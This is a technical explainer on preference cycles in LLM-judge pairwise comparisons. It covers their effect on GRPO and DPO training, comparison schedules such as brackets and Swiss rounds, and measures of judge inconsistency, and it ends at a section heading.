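# Removing cycles from pairwise preferences before training a policy

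## How pairwise judgements become rewards, and what a cycle does to them

Large language models first learn to predict text. Developers then train them further to answer prompts more usefully, and much of this training is reinforcement learning. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The policy writes responses, each response receives a numerical reward, and an update makes high-reward responses more likely and low-reward responses less likely. For arithmetic or coding tasks, a program can check the answer and compute the reward. No such program exists for essays or advice, so the reward has to start from the opinion of a judge, which can be a person or another model.

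In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains to raise that model's output without drifting too far from where it began. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a three-part system. Language models now often replace the human judges. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls pairwise comparison by a language model the de facto standard for this kind of training, and lists Kimi K2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 among the models whose developers used it.

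### Why judges compare instead of scoring

If a judge scores each response separately out of 100, its preferences can't form a cycle, because numbers always have an order. But the scores are coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses, both by scoring each response separately and by comparing the two directly. With separate scores, GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values, and 59.8% of the pairs tied. With direct comparison, which still allowed ties, 3.9% tied. Direct comparison also raised recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge's choices capture, from 21.1% to 61.2%.

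Those recovery figures slightly overstate the judge's ability, since 500 of the pairs set a normal response against a deliberately unhelpful one. The 3,662 pairs on which the scores tied but the reference labels did not are more informative. Comparison produced a verdict on 97.9% of them, with 78.5% accuracy, so GPT-5 could tell most of these responses apart even though the scoring scale had obscured the differences. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) also reports that comparisons were more accurate than scores, by 7 to 10 percentage points, when language models judged attempts at multi-step tasks.

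Comparing is not always better than scoring. In three social-science datasets, *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found that scoring did as well or better, provided the prompt contained five worked examples and the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The resulting fractional scores rarely tie, so averaging may remove the weakness that Landesberg measured. Landesberg also cites evidence that side-by-side formats can amplify a judge's biases on some tasks. Comparing is still a sensible default for open-ended responses, but unlike scores, the verdicts can contradict each other.

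### The preference graph

The preference graph for a prompt has a node for each response and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. A tie adds no arrow. If the judge has compared every pair and called no ties, the graph is a tournament, which has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 arrows for *n* responses. A tournament on four responses, A, B, C and D, has six arrows.

If the earlier letter wins every comparison, no path of arrows leads from a response back to itself, so the graph is acyclic and agrees with the ranking A, B, C, D. If only one verdict changes, so that C beats A, the arrows run from A to B to C and back to A, forming a cycle. Each of these three responses can now reach the other two, so together they form a strongly connected component, which is a maximal set of responses that can all reach one another. D loses every comparison, so it has no outgoing arrows and forms a component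 by itself.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that the responses in a tournament split into ordered components in exactly one way, with every member of an earlier component beating every member of a later one. A cycle therefore leaves the order unclear only within its own component. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them, by margins of 51% to 53%, so the fourth is still clearly the best response.

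A tournament with a cycle of any length must contain a cycle of three. If A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, then the result between B and D creates a triangle. If D beats B, the triangle is B, C and D; if B beats D, it is A, B and D. The same argument works for longer cycles, so a program can check a tournament for contradictions by looking only at triples. This can fail when there are ties. If A ties with C and B ties with D, the four-step cycle remains but there is no triangle, so it is safer to check for cycles using strongly connected components.

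### Why no reward fits a cycle

If the judgements prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a reward r that agreed with all three would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). No number is greater than itself, so no such reward exists.

Liu, Long and colleagues prove the converse as well. Their theorem concerns a population's preferences, where an arrow means that more than half of the people prefer one response to the other. A reward captures those preferences if it gives the higher number to the majority's choice in every pair. For three or more responses, with no pair splitting the population exactly in half, such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

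The second half follows from the fact that every tournament has a path along the arrows that visits each response once. If there are no cycles, each response on the path must beat every later one, so any numbers that decrease along the path can serve as rewards. The arrows don't have to come from a majority, so the proof also holds for one judge's verdicts.

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's are consistent, so a cycle does not by itself prove that anyone made a mistake. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the last third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

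The theorem asks very little of the reward, only that it get the direction of each arrow right. Most preference training asks for more. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference of their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Under this model, the logarithm of the odds that A beats B is r(A) − r(B). The log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) bases its test on this property. If the sum around a cycle is not zero, no single reward can reproduce the pooled preferences. In the example with three groups of voters, each term is log 2, about 0.69, and the sum is 2.08.

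Preferences can fail this stricter test without containing any cycle. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. The ranking A, B, C agrees with all three majorities, but Bradley–Terry scores that match the first two figures imply that A beats C about 84% of the time. Removing cycles therefore makes a ranking possible but doesn't guarantee that the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences.

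### What a cycle does in group-based reinforcement learning

Verdicts reach the policy by two main routes. One is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G responses (64 in the original experiments), and each receives a reward. The update then uses the group-relative advantage, the distance of a response's reward from the group's mean, counted in standard deviations:

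$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G) + \delta}$$

Later versions of the formula, such as the one in *OR Else* (2026), add the small positive constant δ to avoid dividing by zero. Every token of a response has the same advantage, and the update makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Earlier methods trained a second large model to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead.

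GRPO needs one number per response, as the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) stresses, so pairwise verdicts must first be converted into scores. The simplest conversion is the win rate, the share of its comparisons that a response wins. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) uses win rates to train image generators. One of its experiments kept an ordinary scoring model, turned its scores into win rates, and trained on those. Training on the raw scores had made the images drift towards a dark style, and the conversion substantially reduced that drift. Win rates therefore have benefits of their own, and any method for repairing cycles has to improve on them.

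The table works through the four responses under three sets of verdicts, with δ small enough to ignore.

| Verdicts | Wins of A, B, C, D | Win rates | Group-relative advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier letter always wins | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| The same, except that C beats A | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| The same, except that D beats A | 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.33, 0.33 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |

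When C beats A, the policy gets the same push towards A, B and C and learns nothing about which of them is better. D loses the same three comparisons as before, but its advantage changes from −1.34 to −1.73 because the tied win rates reduce the standard deviation, which the formula divides by. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes how this normalisation gives extra weight to groups whose rewards vary little. If the group had consisted of A, B and C alone, all three win rates would be one half and all advantages zero, so the prompt would use compute without contributing to the update.

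If a tournament contains a cycle, at least two responses have the same win rate. If all *n* responses had different numbers of wins, those numbers would have to be *n* − 1, *n* − 2 and so on down to 0. The first response would have beaten all the others, the second all but the first, and so on, which is a ranking without a cycle.

### What a cycle does in direct preference optimisation

The other route skips the reward altogether. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train the policy on pairs, each with a chosen response and a rejected one. The method, DPO for short, minimises this loss over the pairs:

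$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

Here π is the probability under the policy, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually the policy's own starting point, and β is a constant that sets how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the reference. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) serves as the reward, so the loss is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the policy supplying the scores. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger where the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order. Zhang, Yin and Wan (2024) argue in *ContraSolver* that DPO assumes a strict ordering because it assumes a hidden reward, so the preference graph of a consistent judge should be acyclic.

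When DPO trains on the pairs A over B, B over C and C over A, each response is chosen in one pair and rejected in another. The gradient that Rafailov and colleagues give shows the effect of this cycle, if we treat the three implicit rewards as independent (in a real network they share parameters). When the rewards are equal, each pair has a weight of 0.5 and the updates cancel. If A's implicit reward is 1 higher than the other two, the pair A over B pushes it up with weight 0.27, but C over A pushes it down with weight 0.73, so it falls. The combined loss has a minimum of 3 log 2, about 2.08, reached only when all three rewards are equal, which means that the relative probabilities of A, B and C are the same under the policy as under the reference model.

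The three pairs in the cycle push the policy in conflicting directions, and their combined effect is to keep it close to where it started. If other data favour A, the cycle weakens their effect. If the three pairs fall in different batches, the policy moves one way and then partly back.

Repeated training can make matters worse. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, studied a close relative of DPO over many rounds in which each new policy helps to produce the next round's data. They gave three responses a rock-paper-scissors preference, each beating the next with probability ½ + *a*. An even mix of the three is a fixed point, but the policy near it keeps oscillating and never settles whenever

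$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 \beta^2 \lambda^2}{3} > 1$$

In this formula, α measures how closely the reference model follows the latest policy, and λ is the share of responses that come from that policy. A larger β means a more aggressive update, the opposite of its meaning in DPO. With *a* = 0.2, λ = 1 and α = 0.5, oscillation begins when β exceeds 7.5; with α = 0.9, it begins at about 3.8. A fixed reference and gentler updates restore stability, and Chen and colleagues report the same qualitative behaviour for DPO. They also ran the process on 118 cyclic sets of preferences from a dataset of human ratings, where oscillation increased on average with α and with βλ. Because they built those preferences by picking a quality criterion at random for each pair, the experiment shows the effects of cycles but not how often a judge would produce them.

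### Whether repair gives a better signal

A policy can still be trained on preferences that contain a cycle, because win rates can always be computed and the DPO loss can be computed on contradictory pairs. Win rates also tolerate some error without repair. Yu proves that if each verdict has the same independent chance ε of being reversed, the expected update keeps its direction and is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so a flip rate of 25% halves it. In Yu's experiments, however, independent flips at that rate wrecked the training, while errors at the same rate that fell mostly on near-ties barely mattered. Removing a cycle is therefore justified only if the repaired graph guides the policy better than the tied win rates did.

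Deleting a single judgement can sometimes remove every cycle and recover a sensible ranking. In the table's last row, D beats A, but the other five judgements all fit the order A, B, C, D. The graph contains three cycles, and all of them include the arrow from D to A. Deleting that arrow restores the ranking A, B, C, D, with net wins (comparisons won minus comparisons lost) of 2, 1, −1 and −2. Deconflicted Graph Rewards (since renamed Topological Consensus Rewards), a method from Liu, Zhang and colleagues, applies this reasoning by deleting cycle-forming judgements before updating the policy.

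In the row above it, C beats A, which completes a cycle of three arrows that look alike. Deleting one gives the order A, B, C; deleting another gives B, C, A; deleting the third gives C, A, B. Each order disagrees with one verdict, and nothing in the graph favors one order over the others. Repair would replace a tie with a guess, unless the judge also reported how confident it was or someone collected more comparisons. If the three responses really are about equally good, the tie was already correct.

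The steps therefore follow a fixed order. Researchers collect the comparisons, measure how often they contradict each other, and decide whether the contradictions are noise. They then either delete judgements or fit scores that accommodate the contradictions, and train on the result.

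## Collecting the comparisons

A full tournament takes one call to the judge per pair, which is 28 calls for eight responses and 120 for sixteen. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train software agents (language models that fix bugs in real code repositories) on batches of 64 tasks, with eight attempts at each. Comparing every pair of attempts at each task would take up to 1,792 calls per update. Most developers therefore ask for fewer comparisons, and which pairs they skip determines which contradictions they can find.

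### Showing each pair in both orders

Many judges favor a response because of its place in the prompt, and this position bias alone can create a cycle. Suppose A, B and C are equally good and the judge always picks the response shown first. If the program shows A before B, B before C, and C before A, the verdicts form a cycle. If the program orders each pair at random, the eight possible sets of verdicts are equally likely, and two of them are cycles. Showing each pair in both orders solves the problem here, because every pair splits one to one and the program can record a tie. It also doubles the number of judge calls, to 56 for eight responses.

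In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit using responses to a standard set of test instructions. Their judges gave a probability that one response was better. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, averaging this probability over both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer contradictory triples than random order did. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging produced slightly more. For this weaker judge, position had changed at least one of the three verdicts on over 96% of instructions, and averaging left many probabilities close to one half, where a tiny difference decides which response is preferred.

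Swapping the order of the two responses doesn't remove every cycle, even with a good judge. Xu and colleagues still found some cycles among the instructions where GPT-4-Turbo gave the same three verdicts in both orders.

Wu and colleagues use one call per pair, with the two responses in random order, instead of judging each pair in both orders. Randomizing the order keeps position bias from systematically favoring any response, but the bias still adds random error to individual verdicts. With 28 calls, a developer can judge every pair among eight responses once, or 14 of those pairs in both orders.

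### Ties and split verdicts

When the judge calls a tie, or reverses its verdict when the order changes, the program has to record something. There are three common treatments:

- **No arrow.** *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) stores ties as undirected links, separate from the arrows.
- **Half a win each.** In *Reconstruction* (2026), a benchmark that ranks research ideas, two judges each vote once in each order. A judge who votes both ways gives one vote to each side.
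- **Arrows both ways.** Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, a method for cleaning judges' training data, draw two opposite arrows whenever the verdict depends on the order.

The choice of how to treat ties affects both the rewards and the number of contradictions. Suppose A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. A judge that can't detect small differences could easily give these verdicts about three responses of steadily falling quality.

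| Treatment of ties | Wins of A, B, C | Cycle through all three? |
|---|---|---|
| No arrow | 1, 0, 0 | No |
| Half a win each | 1.5, 1, 0.5 | No |
| Arrows both ways | 2, 2, 1 | Yes |

Only counting each tie as half a win recovers the order A, B, C from the win counts. If a tie is instead represented by arrows in both directions, C reaches A through B, so the three responses form a strongly connected component. The method of Yu and colleagues ignores components of two responses and larger ones in which every pair is tied, but it counts this component as contradictory because it contains a clear verdict. Cycle rates from studies that treat ties differently are therefore not directly comparable.

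Net wins avoid part of the problem because a tie adds equally to a response's wins and losses or to neither. Under all three treatments of ties, A has net wins of 1, B has 0 and C has −1.

Developers can also forbid ties. Xu and colleagues found that allowing them increased both position bias and contradictions. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased contradictions, while a checklist of criteria reduced contradictions slightly. Wu and colleagues require a winner but also ask whether the preference is slight, clear or strong. *WATERFALL* (2026), in which a vision model compares video frames from two candidates' runs, permits a verdict of "no valid winner" and records a confidence between 0 and 1. This extra information requires no additional calls and can later help identify the weakest judgement in a cycle.

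### The knock-out bracket

Of the familiar schedules, the knock-out bracket needs the fewest comparisons. With eight responses, the first round has four comparisons, the second has two, and the final has one. Each comparison eliminates one response, so finding a winner takes seven comparisons.

Suppose A beats B, C beats D, E beats F and G beats H in the first round, A beats C and E beats G in the second, and A beats E in the final. These seven results form a tree, so they can't contain a cycle. The judge might still prefer D to A, which would complete the cycle A over C, C over D, D over A. But D was eliminated in the first round, so the program never compares it with A. The judge's preferences can therefore contain cycles that the collected comparisons don't show.

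A new comparison completes a cycle only if earlier comparisons already implied the opposite result. If a schedule never includes a pair whose order is already implied, the collected preferences will contain no cycles, however inconsistent the judge is. A single-elimination bracket is one such schedule, because no chain of earlier matches links two responses when they meet.

The bracket leaves 21 of the 28 pairs unjudged. Of the 2,097,152 ways to fill them in, only 315 give a graph without cycles, one for each ranking that fits the seven results. A cycle would be almost certain if the judge guessed at random, but a real judge is far more consistent, and the bracket provides no evidence about whether that judge's preferences contain a cycle.

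Sorting can also hide cycles. Liu and colleagues prove that every tournament has a path through all its responses by inserting the responses one at a time, each where it fits the arrows between it and its neighbors. A sorting program can work the same way, so it will return an order even when the judge's preferences are full of cycles.

Comparing every response with one fixed opponent, often called an anchor or baseline, also produces a tree. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 language models this way, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. The full set of pairings between models contained no cycle, so the rankings differed because of the sizes of the margins. A developer using a single baseline would have seen only one ranking and missed the disagreement.

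With several fixed opponents, contradictions can appear again. *Tournament Style RL*, presented at ICML 2026, ranks a small set of reference answers before training and rewards each new response according to the share of references it beats. If a response beats a highly ranked reference but loses to a lower one, it may have completed a cycle. The method never compares two of the policy's own responses directly, so it can't detect contradictions among them.

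### Swiss-style rounds

A Swiss-style schedule, borrowed from chess tournaments, eliminates nobody. Every response plays in each round, against an opponent with a similar record. Wu and colleagues run it as follows:

1. If there are fewer than five responses, compare all pairs.
2. Otherwise, set the number of rounds to log₂ *n*, rounded up, plus two, but never more than *n* − 1.
3. Before each round, sort the responses by wins, putting those with fewer matches first among equals.
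4. Pair them from the top, preferring opponents who have not met and who have similar numbers of wins.
5. Ask the judge about each pair, update the wins, and start the next round.

With eight responses, five rounds of four matches give 20 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. Six responses also get five rounds, but these cover all 15 pairs, so the number of comparisons doesn't fall. The reduction is greater for larger groups. With sixteen responses, the same rule gives 48 comparisons instead of 120.

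Connecting eight responses in a tree takes seven comparisons, so cycles can appear with twenty. If no pair is compared twice, the schedule covers all three pairs in 15 or 16 of the 56 possible triples, and only those triples can be checked for three-way cycles. The pairing rule favors responses with similar records, which are probably the hardest for the judge to separate, so the cycle rate in those triples may not represent the whole group.

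Raw win counts are also harder to interpret, because each response has faced different opponents. Some versions break ties with the Buchholz score, the total wins of a response's past opponents. Wu and colleagues instead fit Bradley–Terry scores to the verdicts.

In the experiments, the policy judges its own attempts and compares only those with the same test result. The main version compares failed attempts, so that the policy can learn from tasks where every attempt fails. A policy with 14 billion parameters improved from solving 32.1% of problems on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark to solving 34.7%. Training took 19.86% longer in a measured configuration. A control with random rewards produced no gain, so the verdicts contained useful information. The experiments didn't vary the schedule, so they don't show whether the eight skipped comparisons mattered.

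Xu and colleagues use a related schedule to add one model to an existing ranking. They first compare the new model with one near the middle, then move up or down the ranking depending on the result, much like a binary search. With 20 models, this takes about five comparisons instead of 19, and the resulting rankings matched human preferences almost as well as rankings from all pairs. However, these rankings average over many instructions, which cancels much of the error that would remain with a single prompt.

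### ArenaRL's test of five schedules

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared schedules by training a policy with each one. The policy had 8 billion parameters, and its task was travel planning with search and map tools. Each prompt had eight responses. The judge, Qwen3-Max, scored both responses in a pair, once in each order, and the program added each response's two scores. An exact tie gave neither response a win.

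The best of the schedules that need few comparisons was a seeded bracket. The policy first writes an anchor response by always choosing the most likely next token. The judge compares the other seven responses with the anchor, and the scores give a provisional ranking. The program then draws a knock-out bracket in which the first seed meets the eighth, the second meets the seventh, and so on, so that the strongest responses do not eliminate one another early. Responses are ranked by how far they get, and average scores break ties between those eliminated in the same round. The reward falls in equal steps from 1 for first place to 0 for last.

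The table gives the trained policy's win rate against reference plans from commercial models. Each comparison takes two calls because of the order swap.

| Schedule | Comparisons for eight responses | Mean win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0 | 16.4 |
| Anchor only | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss-style, three rounds | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded bracket | 14 | 32.5 |
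| All pairs | 28 | 32.9 |

Every schedule clearly improved the policy, but the differences between schedules are less certain. The test set had 250 prompts, so a win rate near 32% has a standard error of about 3 points. The seeded bracket and all pairs also differed more on individual tasks than on average. All pairs did better on route planning, by 23.3% to 16.9%, while the seeded bracket did better on local search, by 69.9% to 66.3%. The result is a good reason to try 14 comparisons before collecting 28, but it can't establish that the two are equivalent.

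ArenaRL's main result is a win rate of 41.8%, against 16.4% for GRPO with separately scored responses. That experiment used groups of sixteen, and the same method reached only 32.5% with groups of eight. ArenaRL's judge also received the reasoning and tool calls, while the judge for the GRPO baseline received only the final answers. The gap therefore reflects more than the change from scoring responses to comparing them.

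A seeded bracket can reveal some contradictions. When two responses other than the anchor meet in the bracket, their match completes a triple with the anchor, and the three results may form a cycle. ArenaRL doesn't use this information; it keeps the bracket result and gives the policy eight distinct rewards whether or not the judge was consistent.

### Repeated brackets in Tournament-GRPO

A single unseeded bracket of eight responses gives crude rewards. If each win earns a point, the champion gets three points, the losing finalist two, the losing semi-finalists one each, and the four first-round losers none. The second-best response has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round, and if it loses there, it gets the same reward as the worst.

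Repeating the bracket with a new draw reduces this element of luck. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, compute the rewards for a prompt in these steps:

1. The policy writes eight responses.
2. The program shuffles them and divides them into small groups.
3. The judge picks a fixed number of winners in each group. Each winner gets one point and advances.
4. The program shuffles the winners and repeats the process until few enough remain.
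5. The whole tournament runs *M* times, and the points accumulate.
6. The program rescales the totals so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, adds a point for correct formatting, and passes the sums to GRPO.

With groups of two and one winner per group, each tournament of eight responses is an ordinary bracket of seven calls. Yang and colleagues also tried groups of four with two winners, where two calls reduce the eight responses to four and a third picks the final two.

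The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, searched the web and wrote long research reports. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged them using a list of criteria for each question. In the baseline, the judge compared all 28 pairs once, and the win rates were used as rewards. The table gives overall scores on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark for such reports, as marked by the same 72B model.

| Rewards from | Calls per prompt | After one epoch | After two epochs |
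|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Groups of two, *M* = 1 | 7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Groups of two, *M* = 2 | 14 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Groups of two, *M* = 3 | 21 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Groups of two, *M* = 4 | 28 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| Groups of two, *M* = 8 | 56 | 46.98 | 53.84 |
| Groups of four, *M* = 1 | 3 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| Groups of four, *M* = 2 | 6 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| Groups of four, *M* = 3 | 9 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
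| Groups of four, *M* = 4 | 12 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| Groups of four, *M* = 8 | 24 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

The best tournament setting beat using all pairs by 6.03 points after one epoch (a full pass through the training data) and by 4.52 after two. But scores did not rise steadily with more brackets. After one epoch, three brackets scored 52.28 and four scored 46.33; after two epochs, four scored over 7 points higher than three. Yang and colleagues suggest that different designs suit different stages of training. Each setting had only one training run, so random variation between runs could also explain the pattern.

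Comparing the best of ten tournament settings with a single all-pairs run also favors the tournaments. Averaged over all ten settings, the tournaments scored 47.15 after one epoch and 51.81 after two, so their typical lead was about one point.

Two brackets per prompt have the most consistent record. This setting beat comparing all pairs after both epochs, with half as many calls. It also scored higher on HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark (52.54 to 51.69), where one, three and four brackets all scored slightly below all pairs. When a different judge model, Qwen3-30B, scored the policies from the first epoch, two brackets got 42.02 and all pairs got 35.50. All four bracket settings beat all pairs under this judge, but the order of three and four brackets reversed, with scores of 38.71 and 43.06. Repeating the scoring with this judge changed the results very little, so the choice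 of judge and the variation between training runs are more serious uncertainties.

Fewer comparisons could train a better policy, possibly because brackets distribute the reward differently. If the judge is consistent and all responses have the correct format, a single bracket gives the champion a group-relative advantage of 2.02, while win rates from all pairs give the best response 1.53. The experiment therefore changed the shape of the reward as well as the number of comparisons, so it doesn't show that the omitted comparisons were useless.

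Repeated brackets can reveal contradictions because different draws compare different pairs. Four brackets take as many calls as comparing all 28 pairs, but they cover at most about 19 of those pairs on average because some meet more than once. Tournament-GRPO adds the points, so a cycle across several draws makes the totals more equal, much as it does with win rates.

The number of calls is only a rough guide to the time needed. Training took 88.59 hours with all pairs and 73.05 hours with four brackets, although both used 28 calls per prompt. Two brackets took 62.91 hours. Scoring each response separately took 11.48 hours on average, far less than any of these.

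### Ranking several responses in one call

A judge can also rank several responses at once. One call that ranks all eight supplies all 28 arrows, which can't form a cycle because the answer has to be an ordered list. As with the bracket, the format rules out cycles, so their absence isn't evidence that the judge is consistent. Wu and colleagues tried a similar shortcut, in which the judge saw the whole group and scored each attempt from 1 to 5. It produced no clear improvement in early experiments, and they did not pursue it.

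Agrawal, Nguyen and Kiela (2026), in *BLITZRANK*, combine rankings of small groups and infer the remaining pairs by transitivity. If A beats B and B beats C, their program records A above C without comparing them directly. They illustrate this with a puzzle about finding the three fastest of 25 horses, which race five at a time without a clock. Seven races are enough. The first five cover all the horses, and the sixth is between the winners. The winner of the sixth race has met only eight horses but must be faster than all 24 others. Only five horses can still be second or third, so a seventh race between them identifies both.

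BlitzRank applies the same reasoning to search results, where the aim is to find the best ten of 100 documents:

1. For each document, count how many others stand above it and how many below, including inferred results.
2. Call a document resolved if its relation to all 99 others is known.
3. Take the ten documents with the fewest others above them. If all ten are resolved, stop.
4. Otherwise, choose unresolved documents with the fewest others above them, ask the judge to rank them, add the new arrows, and return to the first step.

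If a cycle appears, the documents in it share a tier, and one of them represents the tier in later calls.

With ten documents per call, the program usually finished after 12 to 15 rounds, having directly compared roughly 600 of the 4,950 pairs. Across 14 datasets and two judges, the program used 42,000 tokens per search, while a method that compared two documents at a time used 324,000. Their ranking quality was almost identical, at 56.9 and 57.0 on a standard measure of whether relevant documents appear near the top.

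Much of this saving comes from ignoring the order of the documents below the top ten. GRPO needs a reward for every response, so it can't stop as early. Eight responses have 40,320 possible orders, and 15 two-way comparisons can distinguish at most 32,768, so sorting them needs at least 16 comparisons in the worst case. With two responses per call, transitivity can therefore guarantee saving at most 12 of the 28 calls. In the best case it saves 21, because seven comparisons determine the whole order if they compare each response with the next one in the ranking.

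Inference also spreads errors. Suppose seven verdicts form a chain from A to H, and the program infers the other 21 pairs. If the judge then wrongly prefers H to A, all eight responses form one cycle, and every inferred ordering is lost. If the judge had compared all the pairs, the graph would contain six three-way cycles that all include the arrow from H to A, so the error would be easy to find. The chain has only one cycle of eight arrows, and deleting any one of them would remove it.

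Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this danger but report that large collapses seem rare with capable judges. In a test on 43 searches, the 100 documents fell into 93.7 tiers on average when each call included ten documents, and 85.3 when each included twenty. Larger calls produced more cycles and slightly worse rankings, perhaps because models attend less to items in the middle of a long list.

An error can also spread without creating a cycle. Suppose the true order is E, F, G, H, A, B, C, D, and the judge correctly ranks A to D and E to H but wrongly prefers D to E. The program then places A, B, C and D above E, F, G and H, so one wrong verdict reverses 16 of the 28 pairs.

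## Measuring how often a judge contradicts itself

Researchers can count a judge's contradictions without human labels because they don't need to know which responses are actually better. Interpreting the count is harder. Published rates for capable language models range from about 5% to 68%, mainly because researchers count different things, compare different numbers of responses and treat ties differently.

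### Measures of contradiction

The simplest measure is the cycle rate, the share of prompts whose preference graph contains at least one cycle. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Judge*, find the cycles with Tarjan's algorithm, which splits a graph into its strongly connected components:

1. Start at any response and follow the arrows to new responses. Number each one on arrival and put it on a stack.
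2. For each response, record the lowest-numbered response still on the stack that the search has found a way back to. At first this is the response itself.
3. After following all of a response's arrows, check whether the recorded number is its own. If so, remove it and everything above it from the stack. These responses form one component.
4. If any responses remain unvisited, start again from one of them.
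5. Report a cycle if any component has more than one member.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. The search numbers A, B and C as 1, 2 and 3. The arrow from C back to A gives C a recorded number of 1. C's other arrow leads to D, which forms a component alone. As the search backs up, B and A also end with a recorded number of 1. Since 1 is A's own number, the program removes C, B and A together and reports a cycle. The work grows only with the number of responses and arrows, so the search takes almost no compute compared with calling the judge.

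An implementation must also pass a detected cycle back up through the nested calls. The pseudocode in the first version of *Taming the Judge* omits this step, so a program copied from it would miss any cycle that the search entered from a response outside the cycle. A later version adds the step.

The cycle rate treats a prompt with one cycle the same as a prompt with twenty. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, therefore also calculate the share of triples that form a cycle. In a tournament, the number of wins *w* of each response is enough to find it:

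$$\text{cyclic triples} = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{w_i}{2}$$

In a consistent triple, exactly one response beats both of the others. A response with *w* wins beats both of the others in *w*(*w* − 1)/2 triples, so adding this up over all responses gives the number of consistent triples. Subtracting that sum from the total number of triples gives the number of cyclic ones. For example, four responses with 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins form four triples, of which three are consistent and 4 − 3 = 1 is cyclic.

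*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) samples up to 1,000 subsets of *K* items and reports the share without a cycle. Fixing *K* allows comparison between groups of different sizes, but results for different values of *K* are not comparable. A subset has 2^(*K*(*K* − 1)/2) possible sets of verdicts (the paper misprints this as 2^*K*), and only *K*! of them fit a ranking. A judge that guesses at random would therefore avoid a cycle in 75% of subsets of three, 37.5% of subsets of four and 11.7% of subsets of five.

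Yu and colleagues measure the share of responses that lie inside a cyclic component. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a valid ranking. For judges that give probabilities, Xu and colleagues also measure how far a triple is from being consistent. If A certainly beats B and B certainly beats C, a simple count treats a 49% chance that A beats C the same as a 0% chance, although 49% is almost consistent.

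These measures can give very different results for the same graph, such as one in which seven responses fit a ranking perfectly except that the last beats the first.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Verdicts that must change | 1 of 21 (4.8%) |
| Cyclic triples | 5 of 35 (14.3%) |
| Subsets of four that contain a cycle | 10 of 35 (28.6%) |
| Responses inside a cyclic component | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| Counts toward the cycle rate | Yes |

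### Why published rates run from 5% to 68%

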